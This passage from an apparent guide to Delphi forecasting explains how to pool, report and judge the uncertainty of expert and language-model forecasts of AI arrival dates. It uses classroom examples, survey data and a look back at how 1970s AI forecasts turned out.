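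The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members all have some real evidence and express it accurately. On such a panel, a forecast of 0.01% should count for much more than one of 5%, because it takes far stronger evidence to justify. The method also handles news consistently. If a successful demonstration doubles every student's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the facilitator can pool the forecasts before or after updating on the news and get the same result. The mean, by contrast, rises from 45% to 54%, which multiplies its odds by only about 1.4.

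However, the result of the geometric method can depend on how the facilitator divides up the future. Suppose two students both give a 40% chance by 2035. The first gives 50% to 2036–2050 and 10% to later or never, while the second gives 10% and 50%. Pooling only "by 2035" and "not by 2035" gives 40% by 2035. Pooling all three periods and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 47%. The arithmetic mean gives 40% either way.

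Using the median requires the fewest assumptions about how the answers arose, and it limits the influence of any one student. It can be far from the mean when the answers are skewed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean estimate among researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was an 18.3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while the median was 10%. Both figures accurately summarize the same answers, so a journalist could report either.

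For a class, the mean is the safest default. Students often write 0% or 100% to mean "I really doubt it" or "surely", and a single 0% makes the geometric pool 0%. Adamczewski had this problem with the AI Impacts data, in which many researchers gave exactly 0% or 100%. Replacing such answers with less extreme ones avoids the problem, but the result then depends largely on the values chosen. In the last row of the table, treating 0% as 1% gives a pool of 28%, and treating it as 0.1% gives 15%.

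### Extremising

All three methods give 80% if two students both say 80%. That is sensible if they have read the same article. But suppose they both started from 50% and each then found a separate piece of evidence that justified 80%, or odds of 4. Somebody who knew both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16, which is a probability of 94%. Forecasters who pool such answers sometimes correct for this by extremising, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. They raise the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1:

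*O*′ = *O*^*d*

With *d* = 1.5, a pooled 80% becomes 89%, and the 40.5% from the dinner-robot example becomes 36%.

The evidence for extremising comes mainly from questions about current affairs. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median, and an extremised version was more accurate still. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for extremising. If each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before, a power of about 1.73 gives the best worst-case guarantee for a large panel.

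The gain from a better formula is often small. On 899 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the mean. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better.) Extremising with a power of 1.55 reduced the score to 0.111, but that power was the best fit for these questions in hindsight. Both averages gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so favouring recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula.

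Extremising, which moves an averaged probability closer to 0 or 1, is hard to justify for a Delphi on AI dates. It corrects for evidence that panel members have not shared with each other, but Delphi feedback is meant to share that evidence. Students who have all read the same list of reasons no longer have much separate evidence to combine.

Pushing away from 50% also assumes that a person with no evidence would say 50%, which is absurd when the question is whether a robot will arrive by the end of next year. Neyman and Roughgarden instead push away from a starting probability that can differ from 50%. On Metaculus, 36% of the questions ended in "yes", and starting from that figure improved the Brier score to 0.106, although nobody could have known the percentage in advance. A new kind of machine has no comparable record from which to take a starting point.

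The effect on a whole AI timeline is worse. If the facilitator extremises the pooled probability for every year, the 50% year stays where it is and the dates for other probabilities move closer to it. With a power of 1.5, a 20% chance becomes 11% and an 80% chance becomes 89%. Extremising is a poor remedy for a panel like the 1964 automation panel, which was already too sure of its dates, because it makes the forecast more confident.

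### Averaging curves

A facilitator can combine people's probability curves by averaging either the probabilities they give for each year or the years they give for each probability. The two methods can produce very different forecasts.

Suppose one student is sure that the dinner robot will arrive between 2029 and 2031, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2049 and 2051. If the facilitator averages their probabilities, the forecast has two peaks, around 2030 and around 2050. The pooled chance of arrival reaches 50% by the end of 2031, stays there for 17 years, and then rises to 100% by the end of 2051. The forecast therefore has no single 50% year, which makes it hard to summarize in a headline, but it represents both opinions accurately.

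If she averages their years, the 10% years of about 2029 and 2049 become 2039, the 50% years become 2040, and the 90% years become 2041. The class now seems almost certain that the robot will arrive around 2040, which both students consider practically impossible.

Averaging the students' years would make more sense if they agreed on how the robot would come about and differed only in their estimation errors, as two builders might when judging how long the same house will take. Even then, the average of 2040 would be a better guess than the narrow range around it. If the students disagree about what is holding robots back, 2040 is no better than a date they were forced to agree on.

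Averaging years also brings back the problem of "never" answers. Adamczewski rejected the mean year for the AI Impacts survey because a few extremely distant years would have made the average impossibly late for almost any probability of the event.

With an odd number of people, the median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. If a majority of students give at least a 40% chance by 2035, the same students' curves reach 40% in 2035 or earlier. But the median can leave out a minority view. If two students expect the robot around 2030 and a third expects it around 2050, the median curve gives 2030 the same probability as the first two students do, while the mean of the probabilities still leaves a one-in-three chance of about 2050.

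### How AI Impacts fits and averages curves

In the AI Impacts surveys, some people name years and others give probabilities, so the researchers can't average the raw answers directly. They first turn each person's three answers into a full curve. The method dates from the first survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported, and has three steps:

1. For each respondent, fit a gamma distribution, a type of curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and has two adjustable numbers controlling how soon and how steeply it rises. If the respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the best curve *F* is the one that makes the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *F*(*t*ᵢ))² as small as possible.
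2. For each year, take the mean of all the respondents' curves.
3. Read off the year in which this mean curve reaches 50%.

The second step averages probabilities, so it keeps separate peaks, as in the example of the two students. The result can differ from the median answer. Among the people who named years for HLMI in 2023, the median answer for when it would have a 50% chance of existing was 20 years away, but their mean curve reached 50% after 17 years.

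The first step sometimes distorts what people wrote. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve couldn't fit all three, it often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

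The cause is the squared error in the formula, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead, −Σ[*p*ᵢ log *F*(*t*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) log(1 − *F*(*t*ᵢ))], which heavily penalises a curve that is nearly certain when the respondent was not. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both changes made individual curves match the responses more closely but made little difference to the pooled result. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones mattered so little.

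The choice of average and the choice of question matter much more. These are Adamczewski's results for the 2023 survey. They include his rerun of the original method, which puts full automation six years earlier than the published 2116.

| What he pooled, and how | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
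| Both questions together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from adding the full-automation answers. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his method gave 50% years very similar to the original ones. The effect of the median is clearest in the last column, where the combined 80% date is seven years earlier than the date for HLMI alone, even though adding the much later full-automation answers should have made it later.

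The median narrows the forecast because it ignores minorities at both ends. A few people who expect AI very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a few who doubt that it will ever come lower the mean in the later years. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve in both directions, and rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". One good reason to prefer the mean is that the answers in his data for full automation by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%, so a few people switching clusters could move the median from one to the other.

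A small panel can avoid curve fitting. If every student gives probabilities for the same four years, the facilitator can average the answers for each year and join the four points with straight lines.

### What to report

Two different classes can produce the same pooled probability of 50%. In one, all nine students are unsure and give the dinner robot a 50% chance by 2035. In the other, five give it 90% and four give it 0%. The students in the second class are confident but disagree, so at least four of them are badly mistaken, and they have much more to gain from another exchange of reasons.

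The same thing happens with whole curves. If the pooled curve is the mean of the individual curves, its variance (the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread) splits exactly into two parts:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean dates

If one student expects 2030 and another expects 2050, each with a standard deviation of one year, the average of their variances is 1 and the variance between their means is 100, so the pooled standard deviation is about ten years. Two students who both expect 2040, each with a standard deviation of ten years, would produce about the same figure, but all of it would come from their individual uncertainty. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the pooled spread alone, so a report should give individual uncertainty and disagreement between students separately.

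Published charts often show just one of them, and it takes care to see which. The newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?* reproduces a chart of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues (2026) in which the shading runs from the median of people's 10% points to the median of their 90% points. This shows how unsure a typical person is. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, which shows how much people disagree. The band in the original AI Impacts charts shows only the sampling error in the average. When it became thinner in 2023, Grace and colleagues had to explain that more people had answered and that the predictions had not converged.

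Forecasters can disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Adamczewski's pooled forecast for 2048 has a median of 20%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60%.

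Experts may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Reporting the spread of a panel's forecasts may therefore inform its members as well as outsiders.

The pooled forecast should include more than one date or probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, uses answers collected in 2019 to give both the year for a given probability (10% by 2034, 50% by 2060, 90% by 2107) and the probability for a given year (18% by 2040, 34% by 2050). Someone planning for an early arrival needs the 10% date far more than the 50% date.

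For the class of nine, suppose the full list of chances by the end of 2035 is 90%, 85%, 85%, 75%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 5%, and that each student has also given a 10% and a 90% year. A short report could then read:

> On average, the class gives a 57% chance of a dinner robot by the end of 2035, and the median 50% year is 2032. The students disagree: the middle half gave chances between 40% and 85%, and gave 50% years between 2029 and 2040. One student does not expect the chance ever to reach 50%. The median 10% year is 2028 and the median 90% year is 2050, which shows how unsure a typical student is.

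## How far a small panel can be trusted

The class of nine gave a median of 2032 for the dinner robot, but nine other students from the same school might have given 2038. The nine might also be keener on robots than their schoolmates, in which case the median for the whole school might be 2045. Even if everyone in the school agreed on 2032, the robot might not arrive until 2055.

A larger panel would make the date steadier and, if the facilitator chose its members at random, closer to the view of the school as a whole. It would do much less to make the date accurate. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, so chance in who replied can have had little effect on its combined date for HLMI. Yet that date was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey. HLMI can arrive only once, so at least one of the two dates must be wrong by more than six years, and a larger sample would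 not have corrected that error.

### The margin of error of a median

Suppose every student in the school has a 50% year in mind, and the facilitator picks nine students at random. Their answers, from earliest to latest, are 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and "never". Half of the school's answers are earlier than the school's median and half are later, so each pick is equally likely to fall on either side of it.

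The school's median can be earlier than 2028, the second answer, only if no more than one of the nine students gave a year before it. That is as likely as getting at most one head in nine tosses. Of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, one has no heads and nine have exactly one:

(1 + 9) / 512 = 2.0%

The chance that the school's median is later than 2060, the second-latest answer, is also 10/512, so the probability that the range from 2028 to 2060 contains the median is 1 − 20/512, or about 96%. For the narrower range from the third answer to the seventh, 2029 to 2040, the probability is 82%.

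This method works whatever the shape of the distribution, even if some answers are "never". But nine random students only narrow the school's median to a 32-year range, most of it on the late side, where the answers are scattered. The table gives the equivalent ranges for other panels.

| Panel size | Answers that bound the wider group's median | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Earliest and latest | 97% |
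| 9 | 2nd and 8th | 96% |
| 12 | 3rd and 10th | 96% |
| 20 | 6th and 15th | 96% |
| 30 | 10th and 21st | 96% |
| 100 | 40th and 61st | 96% |

The 96% refers to the school's opinion. It is not the probability that the robot will arrive between 2028 and 2060.

The calculation also depends on the facilitator picking panelists randomly and independently, which rarely happens in Delphi studies. If students who think household robots are silly don't volunteer, the nine answers won't show that their view is missing. Two friends who have already talked about robots provide less information than two students picked independently. For a panel of volunteers, the range at best shows where the median would settle if the facilitator kept recruiting in the same way. It doesn't show how much those volunteers differ from everybody else, and recruiting more of them won't either.

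Two panels can easily differ from each other by more than either differs from the wider group, because chance affects both. *Scalable Delphi* compares two panels of cybersecurity experts who had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with an AI's help, at each of five levels of AI ability. The panels' estimates were 16.6 percentage points apart on average, and one panel's were consistently lower. Each panel's members answered all five questions, so a few cautious members could have lowered all of that panel's estimates.

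### Errors that people have in common

Even a panel that represents its group perfectly may be wrong about the robot. In his 1967 talk in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, Dalkey gave one guarantee, that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers. If the robot arrives after the median year, everyone who named a year before the median is further off. But this only compares the median with the panel's own answers, so if all nine members are decades too early, the median is too. Dalkey added that a group has at least as much misinformation as any of its members, which people tend to forget when they praise groups for their knowledge.

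How much a panel can gain from its size depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. The mathematics is simplest for the mean, leaving aside answers of "never". A member's error is their answer minus the true year. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of *s* years and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* = 0, knowing one member's error doesn't help to guess another's, and if *r* = 1, all members make the same error.

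The variance of the sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The right-hand side can also be written as *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*. More people shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first alone. For independent people the variance would be *s*² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

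*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper on what makes judges agree, gives the same formula for the equivalent number of independent experts. With *r* = 0.3, twelve people are worth 12/4.3, or about 2.8. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so no number of people with that correlation is worth more than 3.3.

| Panel size | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
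|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Limit | None | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Suppose the errors in individual forecasts have a standard deviation *s* of 10 years. If the errors are independent, the average of twelve people's forecasts has a standard error of 2.9 years. If the correlation *r* between any two people's errors is 0.3, the standard error is 6.0 years, and expanding the panel to a thousand people would only reduce it to 5.5 years.

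Estimating *r* takes many questions, because on any single question the shared error is just one unknown number of years. A class might forecast dates for a dinner robot, a driverless bus, a machine that writes good novels and fifty other things, and turn out, as a group, to be too early on some and too late on others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. The correlation for distant AI dates is still unknown, since too few of those dates have passed. It could well be higher for students who share a teacher and read the same news. Some shared error is also nobody's fault. For example, a war that delayed every robot company would make the whole class's forecasts too early.

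Other errors go in the same direction on nearly every question. A panel of robot enthusiasts may expect everything too soon. If *b* is this average error, or bias, then the panel's expected squared error is

*b*² + *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*

With a bias of eight years, and *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.3 as before, one person's typical error (the square root of this formula) is 12.8 years. A panel of twelve enthusiasts reduces it to 10.0, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 9.7. A facilitator who knew the bias from earlier forecasts could subtract it, but not the correlated part of the error, which changes direction from question to question.

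The same reasoning applies when different forecasting methods agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and treats the agreement between independent methods as strengthening the signal. But agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that the methods are independent. The researchers, traders and modellers have all watched the same AI systems come out, so if those systems are a misleading guide to what comes next, all three methods will be wrong.

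### The diversity prediction theorem

People who favour mixed panels often appeal to a result that Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of answers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *M*, and any true value *T*:

(*M* − *T*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *M*)²

The squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose three students say 2030, 2034 and 2044, with a mean of 2036. If the robot arrives in 2035, their squared errors are 25, 1 and 81, which average 35.7. The variance of their answers is 34.7. The difference is 1, the square of the group's one-year error.

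A group with varied answers can still be far off, even though the formula seems to imply that more variety means less error. The variance of these three answers is 34.7 no matter when the robot arrives. If it arrives in 2050, the members' average squared error is 230.7 and the group's squared error is 196, which means the group missed by 14 years.

Adding variety can also make the forecast worse. Suppose a fourth student joins and says 2090. The variance jumps from 35 to 573, and the mean moves to 2049.5. If the robot arrives in 2035, the members' average squared error rises even more, from 36 to 783, and the group's error grows from one year to 14.5. If the robot arrives in 2050, the newcomer cuts the group's error from 14 years to half a year. The theorem holds in both cases because it follows from the definitions alone, and it would hold even for answers chosen at random.

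In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) sets out the objection that nobody can change the variance while keeping the members' average error fixed, so the theorem can't show that making a group more diverse makes it more accurate. He cites forecasting data from Reia and Fontanari in which groups with more widely spread estimates had larger errors.

Diversity is useful when it lowers *r*. Two students who both say 2035 add nothing to the variance, but their errors may be nearly independent if one has studied the price of robot hands and the other has studied how robots learn. Douven mentions evidence that human groups were more accurate when their members' probability judgments were less correlated, even after the researchers allowed for how good the members were individually. A facilitator who wants diversity should therefore recruit people with different information, whether or not their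 dates differ.

### How many people, and which ones

Dalkey measured how error falls with group size by drawing random groups from his students' answers to almanac questions. The error of the group's median fell quickly at first and was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. He also drew pairs of groups and compared their medians on 20 questions. The medians agreed more closely as the groups got larger, and the improvement was roughly steady between three and eleven members.

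These curves are encouraging, but they can't show what happens to errors that the group members share. All of the simulated groups came from the same pool of students, so a larger group's median moves towards the pool's median, whether or not that is correct. Another of Dalkey's results suggests that the pool's median was often wrong. For groups of about 14, the average error was well above what chance would produce if the students' answers had been scattered around the true figure.

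Dalkey offered a second explanation for the excess. The distributions he built from students' low, middle and high estimates were about three times as wide as the spread of single answers. With that wider spread, the errors were close to what chance would produce. On this reading, the students were less biased than they seemed, but the spread of a group's single answers greatly understated how unsure its members were.

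Hogarth (1978) worked out how many experts to consult when their opinions are correlated. His formula, which *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reproduces, predicts how well the average of *J* experts will correlate with the truth over many questions:

√*J* × *v* / √(1 + (*J* − 1)*c*)

If one expert's answers typically have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth (*v*) and 0.3 with another expert's answers (*c*), the average answer of five experts has a correlation of 0.75 with the truth. The correlation rises to 0.82 with ten experts and 0.86 with twenty, and would reach 0.91 with an unlimited number. Hogarth concluded that groups of 8 to 12 usually come close to the best possible result.

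Hogarth's result is good news for anyone with a class or a small panel, but it leaves out bias. If experts date every invention exactly ten years too early, their dates still correlate perfectly with the true dates. A panel of twelve may therefore be badly wrong even if, as Hogarth's result implies, a thirteenth expert of the same kind would add little.

Choosing better people can help more than adding people. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) compared averaging everybody, following the person who seems best, and averaging a few of those who seem best. In simulations and in 90 existing datasets, the average of five knowledgeable judges was very accurate under a wide range of conditions. Averaging five people cancels much of the individual error that remains when following one person, and it lowers *s* by leaving out the weakest judges, whom an average of everybody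 would include.

*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports similar results from fantasy football, in which millions of people pick professional players and score points when those players do well. Smaller crowds, chosen in advance by their members' past results, beat the large crowd. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* tests ways of choosing such groups from forecasters of economic growth, and reports that building the group through a step-by-step search works more consistently than earlier methods.

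The facilitator has to choose the group before the answers are known, because a panel of 20 contains 15,504 different groups of five, and some will look brilliant afterwards by luck alone. Fantasy football forecasts can be checked every week and economic forecasts every quarter, but it may take decades to check a long-range AI forecast. A facilitator could test the panel on AI questions that settle within months, but nobody knows how well skill at those questions carries over to distant dates.

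Asking members to rate themselves is a poor substitute. In 1967 Dalkey reported that the more confident members, as a subgroup, usually did slightly but consistently better than the whole group. His larger experiments a year later contradicted this every time. He also saw little harm in keeping less knowledgeable people, who may each know something the best-informed member doesn't.

Adding people to a group can make its majority vote less accurate on questions with a right and a wrong answer. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that five to seven people picked at random are likely to do better than a larger crowd at tasks such as predicting the winner of an election. Suppose, for example, that half of the questions are easy and each person gets them right 80% of the time, while the other half are misleading and each person gets them right only 40% of the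 time. A single person is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of five is right on 94% of the easy questions and 32% of the misleading ones, or 63% overall. A vote of 101 people is right on practically all of the easy questions but only 2% of the misleading ones, or 51% overall. The larger group does worse because it is less likely to reach a correct majority by chance on the misleading questions.

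### What agreement is worth, before and after feedback

If a panel's members agree closely before they see each other's answers, that is some evidence that they are right. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error in the first round rose in proportion to the spread of the answers. For single questions, the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26. Spread was more useful when combined with the group's average confidence, which was a much better guide to accuracy than one student's confidence. On questions where the group was fairly confident, its median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were close together and by a factor of nearly 5 when they were widely scattered.

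Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested groups on both almanac questions and real forecasts, 32 of which could be checked. The spread of a group's answers and its average confidence were both significantly better indicators of accuracy for the forecasts than for the almanac questions. These forecasts were about the near future, though, and close agreement about 2045 may only mean that the panelists read the same popular article.

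Agreement that appears only after feedback is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent answers. Suppose nine students independently give dates with a standard deviation of 12 years, so the standard error of their mean is 12/√9, or 4 years. They then see the mean, and each moves halfway towards it, which reduces the standard deviation to 6 years. A facilitator who applied the same formula again would get a standard error of 2 years and report a forecast twice as precise, even though the mean hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about robots.

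The formula fails because each second-round answer is partly based on all nine first-round answers. In this example, the correlation between two students' errors rises from 0 to 0.25, so the nine answers are equivalent to three independent ones. Each student's date is better than before because the student has taken the others' answers into account, but the class's date is exactly as good as it was. A second class whose first answers averaged 2045 would have converged just as closely on 2045.

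The binomial range for the median fails in the same way. If the student who wrote "never" in the earlier example keeps that answer and the other eight move halfway towards 2032, the second and eighth answers become 2030 and 2046. The range shrinks from 32 years to 16, but it no longer contains the school's median 96% of the time, because the nine answers are no longer independent.

A facilitator should calculate any margin of error from the first round. If members share real evidence between rounds, the final date may be more accurate than the first, but the narrower spread of answers doesn't measure the improvement. Comparing the final dates of two panels that never see each other's answers is more informative, though both panels may have started with the same errors.

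### Language models as panel members

A facilitator can now fill a panel in an afternoon by giving copies of a language model different roles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 virtual experts in 40 roles to estimate the probabilities needed to argue that an AI system is safe to release. All 50 are instances of one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Barrett and colleagues recommend the method partly because other people can reproduce the results. Another panel of the same model will give much the same answer, but that agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

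Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little such a panel gains from its size. They asked 15 freely available models to estimate quantities, much as Dalkey had asked his students about telephones in Africa. The models, in teams of 2 to 30 copies, gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Two answers from the same model typically had errors with a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Teams of 30 typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the errors had been independent and free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

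Although the copies did not influence each other in that first round, they made similar errors because they had the same training. All 15 models, for instance, tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Giving the copies different roles adds only a little variety. In *Scalable Delphi*, virtual experts such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. In the first round, different roles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same role on two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points but the gap between models only fell to 4.4, so most of the remaining disagreement was between the two models.

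On one question in that study, most of the panel made the same error. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five virtual experts on each model, eight of ten in all, started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. A facilitator who looked only at the level of agreement would have been reassured. Clearer wording removed most of the problem.

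Using models from several companies helps only a little. The errors of different models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had errors 6.6% smaller than teams made up of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the single most accurate model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer.

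Models' errors are also highly correlated in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some correlation is inevitable on yes-or-no questions, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability on average.

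Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, had the same basic design, or were more accurate. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of most of the systems in these studies and surely make fewer mistakes, but they could still share the mistakes that remain.

Rounds of feedback don't remove shared error either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models see each other's answers and revise over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error common to the copies barely changed. Models that revised without seeing other answers gained at least as much accuracy. Delphi experiments with people have found hints of both results, but much weaker ones.

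Language models may still be good forecasters. *Scalable Delphi* had panels of five virtual experts predict how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests, given other agents' scores. The two leading models in the study were typically off by only about 5 percentage points. However, the panels' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions from a live tournament and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of 925 people. With so few questions, though, only a large difference would have shown up.

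Douven tested 15 models on more questions and got a much worse result. On 94 questions settled after the models' training had ended, so that no model could remember the outcome, the mean of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A formula that weighted the models using earlier questions scored 0.241, and it gave nine of the 15 a negative weight, so its forecast fell when theirs rose. The models could not search for news, but on his main set of questions, people trading on the forecasting site Manifold were far more accurate even at the prices recorded when each model's training data ended.

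Predicting a dinner robot in 2045 is less like anything in these tests than predicting next month's election is, and there is no record of how virtual panels' long-range forecasts turned out. In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) tried ChatGPT in several roles within a Delphi, including as a digital copy of a particular expert, and concluded that it could bring new perspectives to a panel but could not replace the individual experts. That suggests using a language model only to find arguments the panel has missed, and leaving its date out of the median.

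Language models can also affect a panel without being members of it. If all nine students ask the same chatbot before they write down a year, their first answers will share its errors and no longer be independent. Spiro looked for such an effect among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than expected if people were learning the truth. The test would probably have missed a small effect, and Metaculus forecasters are more experienced than most students. In a classroom, the simplest precaution is to collect the first answers on paper before anyone opens a laptop.

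## Forecasts of AI dates by expert panels and how they have fared

Since the 1960s, several panels have forecast when AI would gain certain abilities, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts against what happened. Only some of these panels used the Delphi method. Others answered once or argued openly in teams, so their results are evidence about expert judgment in general, not about the effect of anonymous feedback.

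### A Delphi on intelligent machines in 1973

The RAND panel of 1964 treated AI as one part of automation. Nine years later, four researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute ran a Delphi on AI alone. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed products that AI research might lead to, and asked experts when each would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. It was a true Delphi, in which 41 AI experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw the group's answers before revising their own. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974), their magazine article for engineers, gave the expected prototype dates for nine of the products.

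| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police computers matched fingerprints by the early 1980s; programs matched faces about as well as people from 2014 |
| Factory robot that inspects and assembles parts by sight | About 1980 | Camera-guided robots handled parts in a few factories from about 1980 |
| Medical diagnosis from tests and patients' own answers | About 1980 | Research programs did as well as specialists in a few narrow areas by about 1980 |
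| Game player that can be taught a new game as a person would be | 1980 | One program mastered chess, Go and shogi in 2017, but by playing itself; chatbots could follow newly explained rules from about 2023 |
| Tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | Early 1980s | Programs taught single subjects in the 1980s; open-ended tutoring came with the chatbots of about 2023 |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Home computers took continuous dictation from 1997, and matched people's accuracy only after 2015 |

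The first three dates look good if a prototype only has to work in one narrow setting. The last three are 30 to 40 years too early, and two of them depend on following ordinary language, which the 1964 panel had also misjudged. This time the people running the study had seen the difficulty, and the experts knew about it too, but they had no good way to judge how long it would last. The people running the study explained that a computer would need an enormous store of everyday knowledge just to work out what "it" refers to in a few remarks about a car, a toy and a driveway, and warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future.

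A second group, at a local engineering society's workshop, also agreed that all nine products were feasible and would probably be available within 15 years. The two groups had read the same research, so their agreement added little evidence.

Firschein and colleagues also had practical problems with their survey. The three rounds took each expert about five hours. Some experts disliked the questionnaire but didn't think it worth the effort to correct, so they filled it in half-heartedly. Most rated themselves "moderately expert". The researchers attributed this to modesty among the real experts and inflated ratings among the novices. The researchers learned more by interviewing people after a round, when experts made comments they would not have written down.

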